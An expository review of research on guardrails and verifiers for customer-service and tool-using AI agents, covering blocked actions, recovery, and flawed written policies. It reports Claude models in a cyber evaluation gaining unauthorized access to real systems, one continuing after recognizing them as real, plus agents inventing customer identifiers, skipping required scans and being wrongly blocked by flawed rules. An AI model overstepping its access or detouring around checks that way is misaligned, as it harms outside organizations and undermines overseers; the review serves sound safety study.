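ToolGuardian did no better than chance when it judged tools by their descriptions alone. Watching the tools run improved its results the most. Reading the source code exposed one more malicious tool, but also revealed powerful functions in harmless ones, including a terminal controller that could run programs and capture the screen. ToolGuardian never admitted a harmless tool without restrictions at any level. The test had only 16 tools, so a single changed verdict would noticeably alter these results.

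The system made the right decision on calls in all 20 scenarios. Ravindran and Deochake caution that the catalogue is small and that they designed it together with the rules. Every scenario also used the fullest evidence, so the test doesn't measure how missing or false facts would affect these decisions.

The rule on shell commands can miss a malicious tool when ToolGuardian lacks a fact about it. If the tool contacts the network only on certain dates, the trial runs may never trigger the connection. Without the source code, ToolGuardian then has no fact about network access, and the rule doesn't apply. Ravindran and Deochake concede that trial runs reveal only the behaviour they trigger, and that source analysis can err in the other direction by flagging code that never runs. They write that "determinism is not the same as correctness", because a wrong rule, a missing exception or an incomplete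 fact can still produce a wrong decision.

### A false statement about the environment

An operator can also be wrong about where the agent is working. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes such a mistake. In the company's exercises, its Claude models had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional organization's systems. The prompt stated that the environment was a simulation and that the models had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company whose environment it was using. The prompt also set no limits on where the models could look.

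Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model gained unauthorized access to real systems. The systems belonged to three organizations. Anthropic attributes the incidents more to operational failure than to the models' alignment, because the models were pursuing the assigned task and, for most of each run, mistook the real systems for part of the exercise.

The false statement doesn't explain everything the models did. In the four runs with Claude Opus 4.7, the model eventually recognized that the system was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents that weren't a controlled comparison, and it was still arranging an independent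 review when it published the account.

Anthropic ran these evaluations without the classifiers and monitoring it uses for released models, and it doesn't describe any action guardrail that relied on the false statement. But a guardrail with the rule "attack only simulated systems" would have approved the same actions if it had relied on the prompt to determine which systems were simulated. Anthropic says one measure that could have prevented the incidents was validating every route to the internet before the evaluations began. A network control that blocked all outside addresses would have worked regardless of what was in the prompt.

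## What happens after an action is blocked

Even if the policy is right and the recorded facts are true, blocking a forbidden call doesn't complete the customer's task. The agent may correct the call, go back to a step it skipped or explain why it must refuse. It may also repeat the same call until it runs out of turns. *MENTOR* (2026), which presents a competing guardrail, calls this stalling and reports that it was the most common failure of the other guardrails it tested. In one task, AgentSpec blocked a business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs without telling the agent what to do instead, and five runs ended with no flight booked.

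### Three agent designs with and without a verifier

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether blocking actions leads agents to complete tasks properly. It compared three designs on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench. In the baseline, a model proposes tool calls, which run immediately. In the second design, Triad, a planner chooses the next step, an actor writes the call, and a verifier checks it for general mistakes, such as changing an order before identifying the customer. If the verifier rejects the call, the actor receives the criticism and tries again. The third design, Triad-Safety, works the same way, but its verifier's prompt also includes the policy's procedural rules.

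In each run, either GPT-OSS-20B or GLM-4-9B played all three roles. Each model ran the 165 tasks three times under each of the three designs, for a total of 2,970 runs.

For each run i, let Rᵢ be 1 if the final database is correct and 0 otherwise, and let Vᵢ be 1 if the agent broke a rule at any point. Over n runs, the measures are

- success rate: SR = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ
- safe success rate: SSR = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ(1 − Vᵢ)
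- unsafe success rate: USR = SR − SSR

An agent breaks a rule if it changes data before verifying the customer's identity, makes an irreversible change without explicit consent, or uses identifiers it invented.

On the airline tasks, the baseline GLM-4-9B agent reached the correct database state in 43 of 150 runs, but only one of those runs was free of violations. With Triad-Safety, the agent reached it in 38 runs, seven of them without a violation. This gives a success rate of 25.3 per cent, made up of 4.7 per cent safe success and 20.7 per cent unsafe success, allowing for rounding. The verifier helped a little, but 31 of the 38 apparent successes still broke a rule.

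Safe success stayed below 5 per cent in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, design and domain. In the other, GLM-4-9B reached 5.3 per cent on the airline tasks with Triad, whose verifier didn't have the policy rules. GPT-OSS-20B never exceeded 0.7 per cent. Overall success also changed little, ranging from 3.4 points below the baseline to 2.6 points above it.

The designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, as the baseline. For GPT-OSS-20B on the airline tasks, the average rose from about 32,500 to 90,100 with Triad-Safety. Sah and colleagues call this increase the verifier tax, but some of it comes from the planner. The baseline has neither a planner nor a verifier, so the comparison doesn't show how much each one adds.

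### What the 94 per cent refers to

*The Verifier Tax* reports in its abstract that up to 94 per cent of forbidden actions were intercepted, but its introduction and conclusion apply the figure to runs. The results section supports the abstract. It defines interception as the chance that the verifier stops a forbidden proposal, and gives 94.1 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B in retail. Readers can't check this figure because it isn't in any of the tables. But the table on recovery shows that it can't be a share of runs. For this model in retail, the table lists 188 interventions with Triad and 157 with Triad-Safety, in 345 runs each. At most 54 per cent of runs can therefore have had an intervention, and that count includes tool errors as well as rejections.

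The verifier stopped 94 per cent of forbidden proposals, yet almost no run finished safely, and invented identifiers probably explain much of this gap. In retail, GPT-OSS-20B often looked up a customer using personal details that it had made up, and the simulated shop could accept them. The verifier's prompt requires it to approve every tool that searches for a customer, because the agent needs such tools to establish identity, so the verifier could approve a call that the later audit counted as a violation. In these cases the agent had no block to recover from, so they show a flaw in the verifier's instructions more than a weakness in the agent's recovery.

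Sah and colleagues say in one place that invented identifiers appeared in 93.7 per cent of all retail runs, and in another that they appeared in 93.7 per cent of unsafe successes, so their exact frequency is uncertain. The paper suggests that a program should reject any identifier that doesn't appear earlier in the session, but this wasn't tested.

### How often agents recovered

Sah and colleagues define the recovery rate as

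P(success | at least one intervention)

Success here includes unsafe success. The table below compares this rate with the overall success rate for Triad-Safety, in percentages.

| Model and domain | Success after an intervention | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 20.9 | 23.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 17.4 | 21.5 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 23.9 | 25.3 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 6.1 | 5.5 |

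Runs with an intervention succeeded almost as often as runs overall, so recovery rates are low mostly because these agents rarely complete any task. For GPT-OSS-20B, the abstract's rate of "near 0%" in retail is based on a narrower count that includes only safety rejections. There were only three, and none of those runs succeeded.

Across both designs with a verifier, agents succeeded in 21.3 per cent of runs with no rejection or tool error and in 18.7 per cent of runs with rejections only. The success rate was lower in runs with tool errors, at 13.1 per cent with errors only and 7.7 per cent with both errors and rejections. Difficult tasks probably cause more rejections and more errors, so these differences don't measure the effect of a block.

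Triad-Safety also doesn't enforce its policy strictly. If the verifier rejects three proposals in one turn, the last one runs anyway. This happened in only 28 of the 1,980 runs with a verifier, and one of those 28 succeeded, so counting them all as failures would barely change the results. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a safer way to handle repeated rejections, in which the call stays blocked and a person receives the full history.

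The tests used small models, of 9 and 20 billion parameters, which limits how far the results apply. A model that misreads a rule when acting may also misread it when verifying the action. The results also seem sensitive to the test setup. In a separate experiment, GPT-OSS-20B completed 3.2 per cent of retail tasks within 15 turns, compared with 20 to 22 per cent in the main tests under the same limit. Sah and colleagues warn against comparing the two because the simulated customers behaved independently, but random variation alone seems unlikely to produce such a large gap. Allowing up to 80 turns didn't raise success above 5.2 per cent.

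### Four checks that raised task success

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found in *Reason Less, Verify More* that blocking can help an agent complete tasks. They used the airline tasks of τ²-Bench, where many tools carry out any well-formed call even if the policy forbids it. If an agent cancels a reservation that the customer isn't entitled to cancel, the tool reports no error, but the final database is wrong and the run fails. When the agent was GPT-4o mini, 78 per cent of failures were silent in this way.

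Their guardrail consists of four short Python checks, which read the proposed call and the current database:

- A cancellation must be allowed under the rules on fare, timing, insurance and flown segments.
- A change to baggage must use the right free allowance and must not remove bags against the policy.
- The number of passengers must stay the same.
- The agent must have read a record before changing it.

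If a check fails, the tool doesn't run and the agent receives the reason. If the checking code itself crashes, the call goes ahead.

The agent attempted each of the 50 tasks five times. Successful runs rose from 74 to 105 out of 250, or from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain is 4.0 to 21.2 percentage points. A repeat with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same increase, from 30.8 to 43.1 per cent. The agent also became more consistent, as the chance that all five attempts at a task succeed rose from 8 to 26 per cent.

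The gain appeared mainly on tasks where the checks blocked at least one action. On those 26 tasks, success rose from 13.8 to 33.1 per cent. On the other 24, it rose by 5 points, which could be due to chance.

Most of the benefit came from the cancellation check. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution and counted the block as false if the solution included the call. None of the cancellation check's 161 blocks were false, but 40 of the baggage check's 42 were. When the researchers removed checks one at a time from a larger set of five, success fell only when they removed the cancellation check. A deterministic check can therefore be consistently wrong, so an operator has to audit each one.

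In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. With the checks, agents handled it correctly in all 16 attempts across several settings, compared with at most one in 16 without them. In a similar example of recovery from Sah and colleagues, a customer claimed to have booked ten hours earlier, but the record showed an older booking, and the verifier blocked the refund. The agent then explained the rule and transferred him to a person, which counted as success.

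In both tasks, the correct outcome is no refund or cancellation, so blocking the action largely achieves it. Recovery is harder if the agent has to find another action. In another of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the same check repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts.

The checks also seemed to help a stronger agent. Success for GPT-5.2 rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but the confidence interval for the gain starts at 0.4 points and nobody repeated the test. On three tasks where the checks blocked actions, GPT-5.2 did worse with them than without them. In retail, where the tools already reject many forbidden calls, success on eight tasks fell from 62.5 to 57.8 per cent. This drop could be due to chance, and a coding mistake in the checks explains most of it.

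The gain might be smaller on new tasks, because Reddy and colleagues wrote the checks from the policy and tested them on a single set of tasks. They didn't test whether stating the same rules more forcefully in the prompt would help as much. They also measured only whether the agent completed the task, not whether it did so safely.

### What the agent learns from a block

The reason given for a block may matter as much as the block itself. In *MetaPermit* (2026), when an agent using MiniMax-M2.7 was told only that a call had been denied, it completed the user's task in 32.5 per cent of blocked cases and was denied at least once more in 70 per cent. When it received no message, the figures were 34.9 and 77 per cent. A structured explanation of which condition had failed improved recovery.

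Agents recovered from a LeanGuard denial more often when it came with an explanation, but the explanation did little to improve their chance of success after recovering. Sankar and colleagues report that about three-quarters of runs succeeded after the agent recovered, with or without an explanation, compared with about 35 per cent when it never recovered.

An agent can also recover in the wrong way. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must scan a file before uploading it. If the scanner is unavailable, the agent may complete the task by using another scanner or by uploading the file without a scan. The same risk arises after a block if the guardrail covers only one of several tools that can do the job. As Ray showed, tests that never block an action won't reveal whether an agent does this.

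### Guiding the agent through a procedure

In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang, who built PolicyGuard, describe a second system that tells the agent what to do before it makes a mistake. GPT 5.4 first turns the policy into a graph. Each node is a required step, such as identifying the customer, checking a bill or obtaining consent, and each edge leads to the next permitted step. The researchers checked the graphs against the policies by hand but didn't edit them.

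At run time, a verifier model reads the conversation each time the customer writes. It tracks each open request's position in the graph, moves forward to the first step the agent hasn't completed, and prompts the agent to do that step. The verifier accepts facts about eligibility only from tool results, but takes choices and consent from the customer's messages.

The graph lets PolicyGuide address mistakes that a check on database changes can't catch. In telecom, for example, the agent must diagnose a phone fault by asking the customer to try settings in a certain order. The customer makes the repairs, and in some tasks the agent makes no change that a guardrail could check. Kang and colleagues prove that an ideal verifier can keep every run within the procedure if and only if it checks each action that could be the first to depart from the procedure, whether that action is a message or a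 tool call.

In tests, the system used GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier. The table shows the percentage of tasks that succeeded in all four attempts.

| Domain | No guardrail | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Retail | 59.6 | 60.5 | 61.4 |
| Telecom | 19.3 | 20.2 | 61.4 |

The telecom gain is large and statistically clear. In the airline domain, PolicyGuide did better than no guardrail, but its lead over PolicyGuard could be due to chance. In retail, its differences from both could be due to chance. These results fit the structure of the policies, since steps that must follow the outcome of an earlier step make up 54 per cent of the requirements in telecom but less than 5 per cent in the other two domains.

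Giving the agent the graph wasn't enough. Of 40 telecom tasks, the agent completed 32.5 per cent in all four attempts when it had the graph in its prompt and no verifier. It completed 35.0 per cent with a verifier that had only the policy text, and 67.5 per cent with the verifier and the graph together.

Kang and colleagues also checked whether agents followed the telecom procedure, which is a closer measure of safe success than the final state of the database. Of 160 runs without a guardrail, 79 reached the right result, and 28 of those also followed every applicable step. With PolicyGuard, 88 runs reached the right result, but only 21 of those followed every step. With PolicyGuide, 142 runs reached the right result and 90 of those followed every step, about three times as many as without a guardrail. Even so, more than a third of the PolicyGuide runs that reached the right result broke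 the procedure.

PolicyGuide gives up strict enforcement so that the agent can keep working. It intercepts the first unauthorized change after each customer message, then lets further changes through until the customer writes again. In simulated tests at 13 points in recorded runs, it blocked every first attempt and allowed every immediate retry. It also made tasks take five to six times as long, and the verifier cost 34 to 56 cents per task.

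When the policy contains a mistake, a guide also steers the agent toward following it. For example, under Kang and colleagues' reading of the $50 rule, a guide would steer the agent away from paying the silver member.

### A gate that allows a limited number of revisions

*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a gate that returns doubtful actions to the agent with feedback. Before deployment, Claude Opus 4.6 turns the policy into Python checks, yes-or-no questions and a logical rule that combines the answers. At run time, the Python code checks dates, amounts and other facts in tool results. A separate model called Kev answers the questions that depend on the conversation. Kev returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text, and an answer counts as "no" only if

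P(yes) ≤ 0.05

The gate flags a data-changing call if the code finds a violation or the answers fail the rule. The agent then sees what went wrong and may revise the call, ask the customer a question or explain a refusal. After two revisions, its next proposal runs unchecked.

In telecom, JevAct also checks attempts to give up. If the agent tries to transfer the customer or says that nothing more can be done, Kev looks for required troubleshooting steps that the agent hasn't tried. The agent receives a list of these steps and one chance to continue. This can catch some failures to act, unlike a check on tool calls alone.

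All eight models tested in telecom improved. The share of tasks that succeeded in all three runs rose by an average of 16.9 points, and for Claude Opus 4.6 it rose from 39.5 to 80.7 per cent. In airline, four models improved and two got worse. GPT-4.1 rose from 36 to 46 per cent, while GPT-OSS-20B fell from 48 to 44 per cent, a difference of only two tasks out of 50.

The telecom gain may depend on which model plays the simulated customer. The main tests used GPT-4.1. When GPT-OSS-120B played the customer instead, the gain disappeared, with a change of −1.8 points (confidence interval −7.9 to 4.4).

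A further test compared the gate with simply giving the agent a second chance. With GPT-4.1 as the airline agent, sending back every data-changing call once raised the share of tasks that succeeded in all three runs only from 26 to 28 per cent, while the full gate raised it to 40 per cent. With GPT-OSS-120B, sending calls back at random worked as well as the gate, and both raised the share from 32 to 42 per cent. Some of the improvement after a block can therefore come from making the agent reconsider, even if the guardrail had no good reason to block the call.

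The gate also misses calls that comply with the policy but aren't what the customer wanted. Of 101 incorrect airline calls, 42 violated none of the compiled questions.

### Why the results differ

The airline results show how differently these designs performed. The success rates below are averages over single attempts.

| Guardrail and agent | Checker | After repeated rejections | Success without guardrail | Success with guardrail |
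|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triad-Safety, GPT-OSS-20B | The agent's own model | Accepts the third rejected proposal | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| Four database checks, GPT-4o mini | Python code | Keeps blocking | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| PolicyGuide, GPT 5.4 | A model with a workflow graph | Allows retries until the customer writes again | 64.0% | 77.5% |
| JevAct, GPT-4.1 | Python code and a separate model | Accepts the next proposal after two revisions | 52.0% | 65.3% |

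The checker is a more likely cause of the pattern than strictness, which doesn't explain it because PolicyGuide and JevAct also let some rejected calls through. In a single-run test of JevAct with GPT-4.1, the Python checks alone raised airline success from 50 to 68 per cent, and adding Kev's questions raised it only to 72 per cent. Code that calculates whether a booking is less than 24 hours old won't repeat the agent's misreading of the date, but a verifier using the agent's own model might. However, PolicyGuide also paired each agent with a verifier using the same model and still did well, so sharing a model can't be the whole explanation.

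The test setup probably matters too. In Sah and colleagues' study, GPT-OSS-20B without a guardrail succeeded in only 22.7 per cent of airline runs. In the tests of JevAct, the same model completed 48 per cent of airline tasks in all three runs, so its average success rate was at least 48 per cent. Sah and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B to simulate the customer, while the JevAct tests used the more capable GPT-4.1. The prompts and benchmark versions also differed. An agent that struggles with the basic conversation is unlikely to complete a task after a block, however good the feedback is.

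The studies also measure success differently. Reddy and colleagues score the final state, so their checks can raise success without preventing every violation. Sah and colleagues reject a success if the agent broke any of their rules along the way, including in an identity lookup that their verifier had to approve. This explains much of the gap between their safe success rates and the success rates in other studies, but not why their verifier left overall success unchanged.

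Kamath and colleagues' formal checks roughly doubled safe success for Qwen3-32B, so low safe success isn't inevitable. Researchers could test the disagreement directly by adding Reddy and colleagues' database checks to Sah and colleagues' agents, keeping the customer and tasks the same, and counting safe successes.

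## When the written policy differs from what its owner requires

If the rule behind the blocks is wrong, the silver member will get nothing, even from an agent that recovers well from every block. *PolicyBank*, by Choi and colleagues, makes this objection to all enforcement frameworks that assume a complete and correct specification. When a policy has gaps, these frameworks "faithfully enforce the flawed specification". The paper names GuardAgent, ShieldAgent, VeriGuard, Progent and the monitor by Palumbo and colleagues as examples.

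### An assumption that most developers state

Researchers do state this assumption. Choi and colleagues call it "critical" and "unexplored", not unstated. The guarantees stated for FORGE, VeriGuard and LeanGuard all depend on a correct specification. Sankar and colleagues add further conditions for LeanGuard, for example that the software linking it to the tools reports the environment accurately and that every consequential call passes through the monitor. Kamath and colleagues come closest to leaving the assumption unstated.

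Some of the critics helped build the systems they criticize. Tomas Pfister and Long Le co-authored the VeriGuard paper, and Somesh Jha co-authored the paper on Palumbo and colleagues' monitor.

Cases where the written policy is wrong are largely unexplored. VeriGuard can ask a user about ambiguities, and ShieldAgent can learn to give a bad rule less weight, but the tests of both systems took the policy as given. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of security research, reports that every enforcement paper in its collection assumes that a trustworthy author specified the policy correctly. According to the review, none of them studies a policy that is wrong, contradictory or too permissive by mistake, or one whose author granted broad permissions under time pressure because narrower ones take more work.

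A mistake in the policy doesn't refute a guarantee that is conditional on the policy being correct. The criticism applies more to an operator who installs such a guardrail and concludes that customers will get what the company owes them. Choi and colleagues regard PolicyBank, which improves the specification, as complementary to guardrails, which enforce it. Amer and colleagues similarly point out that even if a program enforces a rule exactly, someone is still responsible for choosing the rule, judging whether it is adequate and revising it when circumstances change.

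### Four gaps in three classes

Choi and colleagues studied flawed policies using the τ-bench tasks whose annotated answers contradict the policy document. They treated the document as the written policy and the annotated answer as what the policy's owner requires.

They looked for such cases among tasks that Gemini 3.0 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 consistently failed. They used a language model and their own inspection to separate failures caused by the policy from failures caused by weak reasoning. This left four policy gaps, which they sorted into three classes.

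In the first class, ambiguous scope, a rule gives examples and the agent treats them as a complete list. The airline's travel insurance pays a full refund if the customer cancels for "health or weather reasons". In one task, a customer wants to cancel all future flights longer than four hours. In the expected answer, the agent cancels the insured flights, although the customer's reason is unrelated to health or weather.

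A policy is missing an exception when a general ban omits a case the owner would allow. The shop's policy lets customers exchange a delivered item only for a different option of the same product, such as another colour. A customer whose office chair arrived with broken pieces asks to exchange it for an identical one. The policy forbids this, but the expected answer is to make the exchange. The airline's rule on LaGuardia and JFK is also missing an exception, because the expected answer allows the switch.

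A false dependency makes one thing depend on another when the owner considers them unrelated. The $50 rule, for example, makes compensation for a delay depend on whether the customer wants to change or cancel.

Choi and colleagues describe the classes in words. The table shows the three examples in symbols and omits conditions that the written policy and the requirement share.

| Class | The written policy permits the action if | The requirement permits it if |
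|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous scope | insured ∧ reason ∈ {health, weather} | insured ∧ reason ∈ R, where R also contains other reasons |
| Missing exception | new item ≠ old item | new item ≠ old item ∨ old item is defective |
| False dependency | delayed ∧ eligible ∧ wants to change or cancel | delayed ∧ eligible |

The written policy in each row, like the rule on airports, is too strict, because the requirement permits everything the policy permits and something more. Each class could also produce a policy that is too permissive, but the published examples include none. A shop might grant a general right to exchange goods and forget to exclude used ones.

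The class names fit the examples only loosely. The insurance rule is hardly ambiguous, and the appendix to *PolicyBank* describes it as an explicit limit to two reasons. Choi and colleagues also call a false dependency a "logical contradiction", but the $50 rule contradicts only the expected answer, not another rule in the policy.

Each gap has a clarification, a corrected statement of the rule. Even a careful clarification can introduce a new mistake. Under the written policy, a delayed passenger can qualify for compensation through silver or gold status, insurance or a business-class ticket. The full clarification of the $50 rule lists status and insurance but omits business class. Read literally, it denies compensation to business-class passengers who have neither status nor insurance.

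### Thirty follow-up tasks

Ten tasks in τ-bench depend on one of the four gaps. Choi and colleagues derived three follow-up tasks, which they call sister tasks, from each of the ten. Of these sister tasks, 21 are for the airline and 9 are for the shop.

The first follow-up removes complications. In the chair example, the customer asks for the same chair from the start instead of changing his mind. The second tests the same gap with a different customer, whose cycling helmet arrived cracked. The third adds a difficulty to the second by having the customer with the helmet also ask to return a thermostat. The silver member with a party of three comes from the second follow-up to one of the compensation tasks.

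Agents are able to perform the actions in these tasks, so a failure should usually indicate a problem with the policy. That inference is weaker for the third kind of follow-up, on which agents did worse even when they had the clarification. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the more complex reasoning these follow-ups require.

The 30 tasks cover only four topics. Of the 21 airline tasks, nine concern compensation, nine concern insurance and three concern the change of airport. All nine retail tasks concern identical replacements for faulty goods. An agent that learns only the compensation rule can therefore raise its airline score by up to 43 percentage points.

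### How PolicyBank corrects its rules

PolicyBank leaves the policy document unchanged. It gives the agent a memory of rules, and a second model, the Policy Agent, revises that memory after each task.

Before the first task, the Policy Agent reads the policy, the database structure and the tool descriptions, and writes an initial set of entries. Each entry covers one capability of a tool, because the same tool can serve cases with different rules. For example, an agent uses the same function to cancel insured and uninsured bookings, but the conditions differ.

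Each entry describes when the capability applies, what the agent must check first, who is eligible and what the agent should do. It ends with a "key insight", which records how the owner's wishes differ from the text. Based on the published clarification, a corrected entry on compensation might look like this:

- Trigger: the customer complains about a delayed flight.
- Preconditions: the flight record confirms the delay.
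- Eligibility: the customer has silver or gold status, or the booking includes insurance.
- Action: offer a certificate worth $50 per passenger.
- Key insight: the customer doesn't have to want a change or cancellation.

The agent can call a tool named `retrieve_policy` whenever the customer makes a new kind of request. The agent receives a list of capabilities, selects the relevant ones and gets their full entries. This performed only slightly worse than giving it the whole memory at once.

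After the conversation, a developer marks the result as pass or fail and, in the default setting, also explains what the agent should have done. The Policy Agent compares this feedback with the transcript and works out whether the agent reasoned badly or the rule was wrong. It then adds an entry to the memory, revises one or leaves the memory unchanged. The agent starts the next task with this memory.

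The memory thus produces a series of interpretations of the policy, one after each task. With π_spec^(t) for the interpretation after task t, the goal is

Gap(π_spec^(t), π_req) → ∅ as t → ∞

This formula defines the problem. Choi and colleagues don't prove that PolicyBank solves it, and a single update can widen the gap.

PolicyBank isn't a guardrail, because the agent can still ignore or misapply an entry in its memory. An operator who wanted to use PolicyBank with a guardrail would have to keep the two consistent. If the agent followed a memory entry and tried to pay the silver member while the guardrail still enforced the original document, the guardrail would block the payment. Choi and colleagues leave combining PolicyBank with formal verification to future work.

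### Where the 82 per cent comes from

Choi and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as agents. They put the original tasks in five random orders and placed each set of follow-up tasks directly after the task it came from. Gemini 3 Pro served as the Policy Agent and the simulated customer in every test.

With Gemini 3 Pro as the airline agent, the average success rate on the follow-up tasks was 0.01 without a memory and 0.74 with PolicyBank. When the feedback consisted of the hand-written clarification, success reached 0.90. PolicyBank therefore closed this share of the distance between having no memory and having the right rule:

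(0.74 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.82

This matches the abstract's claim that PolicyBank closes "up to 82% of the gap", where "gap" means the difference between two success rates, not the policy gap.

The share is smaller if an agent has to succeed repeatedly. The chance that all four attempts succeed was 0 without a memory, 0.48 with PolicyBank and 0.87 with the clarification. On this measure, PolicyBank closed

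(0.48 − 0) / (0.87 − 0) = 0.55

or 55 per cent of the distance. Of the 21 tasks, the agent completed 15 or 16 in an average attempt, but only about 10 in all four. With the clarification, it completed almost as many in all four attempts as in an average one. For an airline that wants to treat equal customers equally, the second measure is the more useful one.

Choi and colleagues report the clarification's results only for this combination of model and domain, so readers can't calculate the same shares for the other three. The table gives success rates on the follow-up tasks for all four combinations. ReasoningBank is an existing memory system that stores lessons from both successes and failures.

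| Agent and domain | No memory | ReasoningBank | PolicyBank | No memory, all four attempts | PolicyBank, all four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, airline | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, airline | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, retail | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, retail | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.67 |

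PolicyBank had the highest score in every row. Two other memory systems, Synapse and Agent Workflow Memory, learn only from successful runs and never scored above 0.39. Success on the original tasks rose by 0.02 to 0.07 with PolicyBank, so the new rules don't seem to have caused much harm elsewhere.

The abstract also claims that existing memory systems have near-zero success when the policy has a gap. That is true of Synapse and Agent Workflow Memory with Gemini 3 Pro on the airline tasks. In the other three combinations of model and task domain, agents without any memory already scored between 0.30 and 0.47, and ReasoningBank reached 0.64 in one of them. These scores are also evidence against the stronger claim that agents are "structurally incapable" of handling such gaps without a way to update the policy. Claude Opus 4.5 may have read the rules generously or broken them, and the success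 rates don't show which.

Choi and colleagues looked for the gaps in tasks that four models consistently failed, and later tested two of those models. This makes low scores without a memory more likely, because a flawed rule that a model could resolve with common sense would probably not have entered the test set. The results therefore show that PolicyBank can correct rules on which these models fail, but not how often a flawed rule causes failure.

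### How much the feedback gives away

Most of PolicyBank's improvement depends on the developer's explanation. The table compares the types of feedback for Gemini 3 Pro in the airline domain.

| Feedback | Follow-up tasks, average attempt | Follow-up tasks, all four attempts | Original tasks, average attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no memory) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| Pass or fail | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
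| Pass or fail, with an explanation | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Hand-written clarification | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.68 |

When the only feedback is "fail", the Policy Agent has to guess which rule was wrong, and it solved no follow-up task reliably. Choi and colleagues argue that requiring an explanation is realistic, because a developer who reports a failure will naturally mention what should have happened.

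How much the Policy Agent has to do depends on what the developer writes. Choi and colleagues give two examples. In the first, the developer writes only that "compensation should have been offered for this task", so the Policy Agent has to find the faulty condition. In the second, the developer writes that compensation is due "regardless of modification intent". That is already the corrected rule, and the Policy Agent only has to write it into the right entry. Choi and colleagues argue that the hard part of maintaining a policy is finding the faulty clause, not editing the text, but a developer who can write the second explanation has already found the clause.

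The Policy Agent's instructions also contain hints. They include the general types of policy gap, as Choi and colleagues explain, but some of the examples are very close to the test cases. One is that a phrase such as "if user wants to X" often indicates when to check eligibility and isn't itself a condition. Another is a policy that limits insured cancellations to specific reasons when customers expect broader protection. Together, these hints cover the gaps behind 18 of the 21 airline tasks.

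The hints can't explain the whole result. If the Policy Agent had the same instructions in every comparison, those instructions did not raise the airline score above 0.31 when the feedback was only pass or fail. The retail tasks are better evidence, since the instructions have no comparable example about replacing a faulty item with an identical one. PolicyBank still raised the retail scores from 0.31 to 0.83 and from 0.47 to 0.78. But those nine tasks all test one rule, so they show only that the method worked on one gap without a specific hint.

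### A correction that went too far

Choi and colleagues trace how one entry on cancelling insured bookings changed over a series of tasks. At first, the entry followed the policy's wording, and the agent refused a cancellation that the expected answer for task 44 allows. After feedback on that task, the Policy Agent broadened the entry, and the agent succeeded on the follow-up tasks.

The new entry was too broad. In task 47, the agent cancelled a booking for a customer who had chosen not to travel and wasn't entitled to the cancellation. After feedback on this mistake, the Policy Agent narrowed the entry again, without returning to the original wording. The final version distinguishes unforeseen reasons from voluntary ones.

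The first revision removed some cases from the policy gap and added others. Before it, the agent refused actions that the owner wanted to allow, and afterwards it took one that the owner wanted to forbid. Task 47 happened to expose the mistake. In a deployed system, the overly broad rule would stay in memory until somebody noticed a wrongful cancellation, and customers who wrongly receive a refund have less reason to report it than those who are wrongly denied one.

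Choi and colleagues state the insurance requirement in three ways, so it is also unclear which rule the Policy Agent should have learned. In their summary of the test cases, insurance covers "legitimate unforeseen circumstances". In the full clarification, it covers any reason the customer gives. In their account of how the entry changed, it covers unforeseen reasons but not voluntary ones. One follow-up to task 44 requires the agent to cancel because of a "change of plans", which sounds voluntary. An agent that applied the final entry strictly might therefore fail a task it had passed earlier.

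A real owner may not have a fixed requirement that settles every case, although the formal definition assumes one. Amer and colleagues note that people can express a wish imprecisely or discover a flaw in something they sincerely wanted. In the second case, even a policy that matched the requirement perfectly would need to change.

### What a guardrail would have done

Choi and colleagues argue in *PolicyBank* that guardrails enforce flawed policies, but none of their experiments includes a guardrail. The argument hardly needs testing for a guardrail that applies formal rules, as the AgentSpec rule that stops the silver member's certificate illustrates. A guardrail that uses a language model might let such a payment through, and only a test could show how often.

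The scores without a memory give a rough estimate of the harm. Suppose that a guardrail reads the policy as Choi and colleagues do and enforces it without error. By design, each follow-up task requires an action that this reading forbids, so agents would fail all of them. Claude Opus 4.5 would lose the 30 per cent of airline runs and 47 per cent of retail runs in which it succeeded without a memory. Gemini 3 Pro would lose 31 per cent in retail but only 1 per cent in the airline domain, where it almost never proposed the right action. PolicyBank's gains would disappear too, unless someone updated the guardrail.

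These losses apply only to tasks that contain a flawed rule. Choi and colleagues report that 10 of the 164 original tasks in the two domains do, or about 6 per cent. This figure is a poor estimate for real companies because the search could find only gaps that made the models fail, and the benchmark's designers wrote both the policy and the answers.

Tests of guardrails offer a little indirect evidence. The airline tasks that Sankar and colleagues used include the ones whose expected answers include compensation for passengers who keep their bookings, so some of the 38 calls that LeanGuard's compensation rule blocked may have been payments those answers require. A direct test would run the 30 follow-up tasks twice, first with a guardrail built from the original policy and then with one built from the clarifications.

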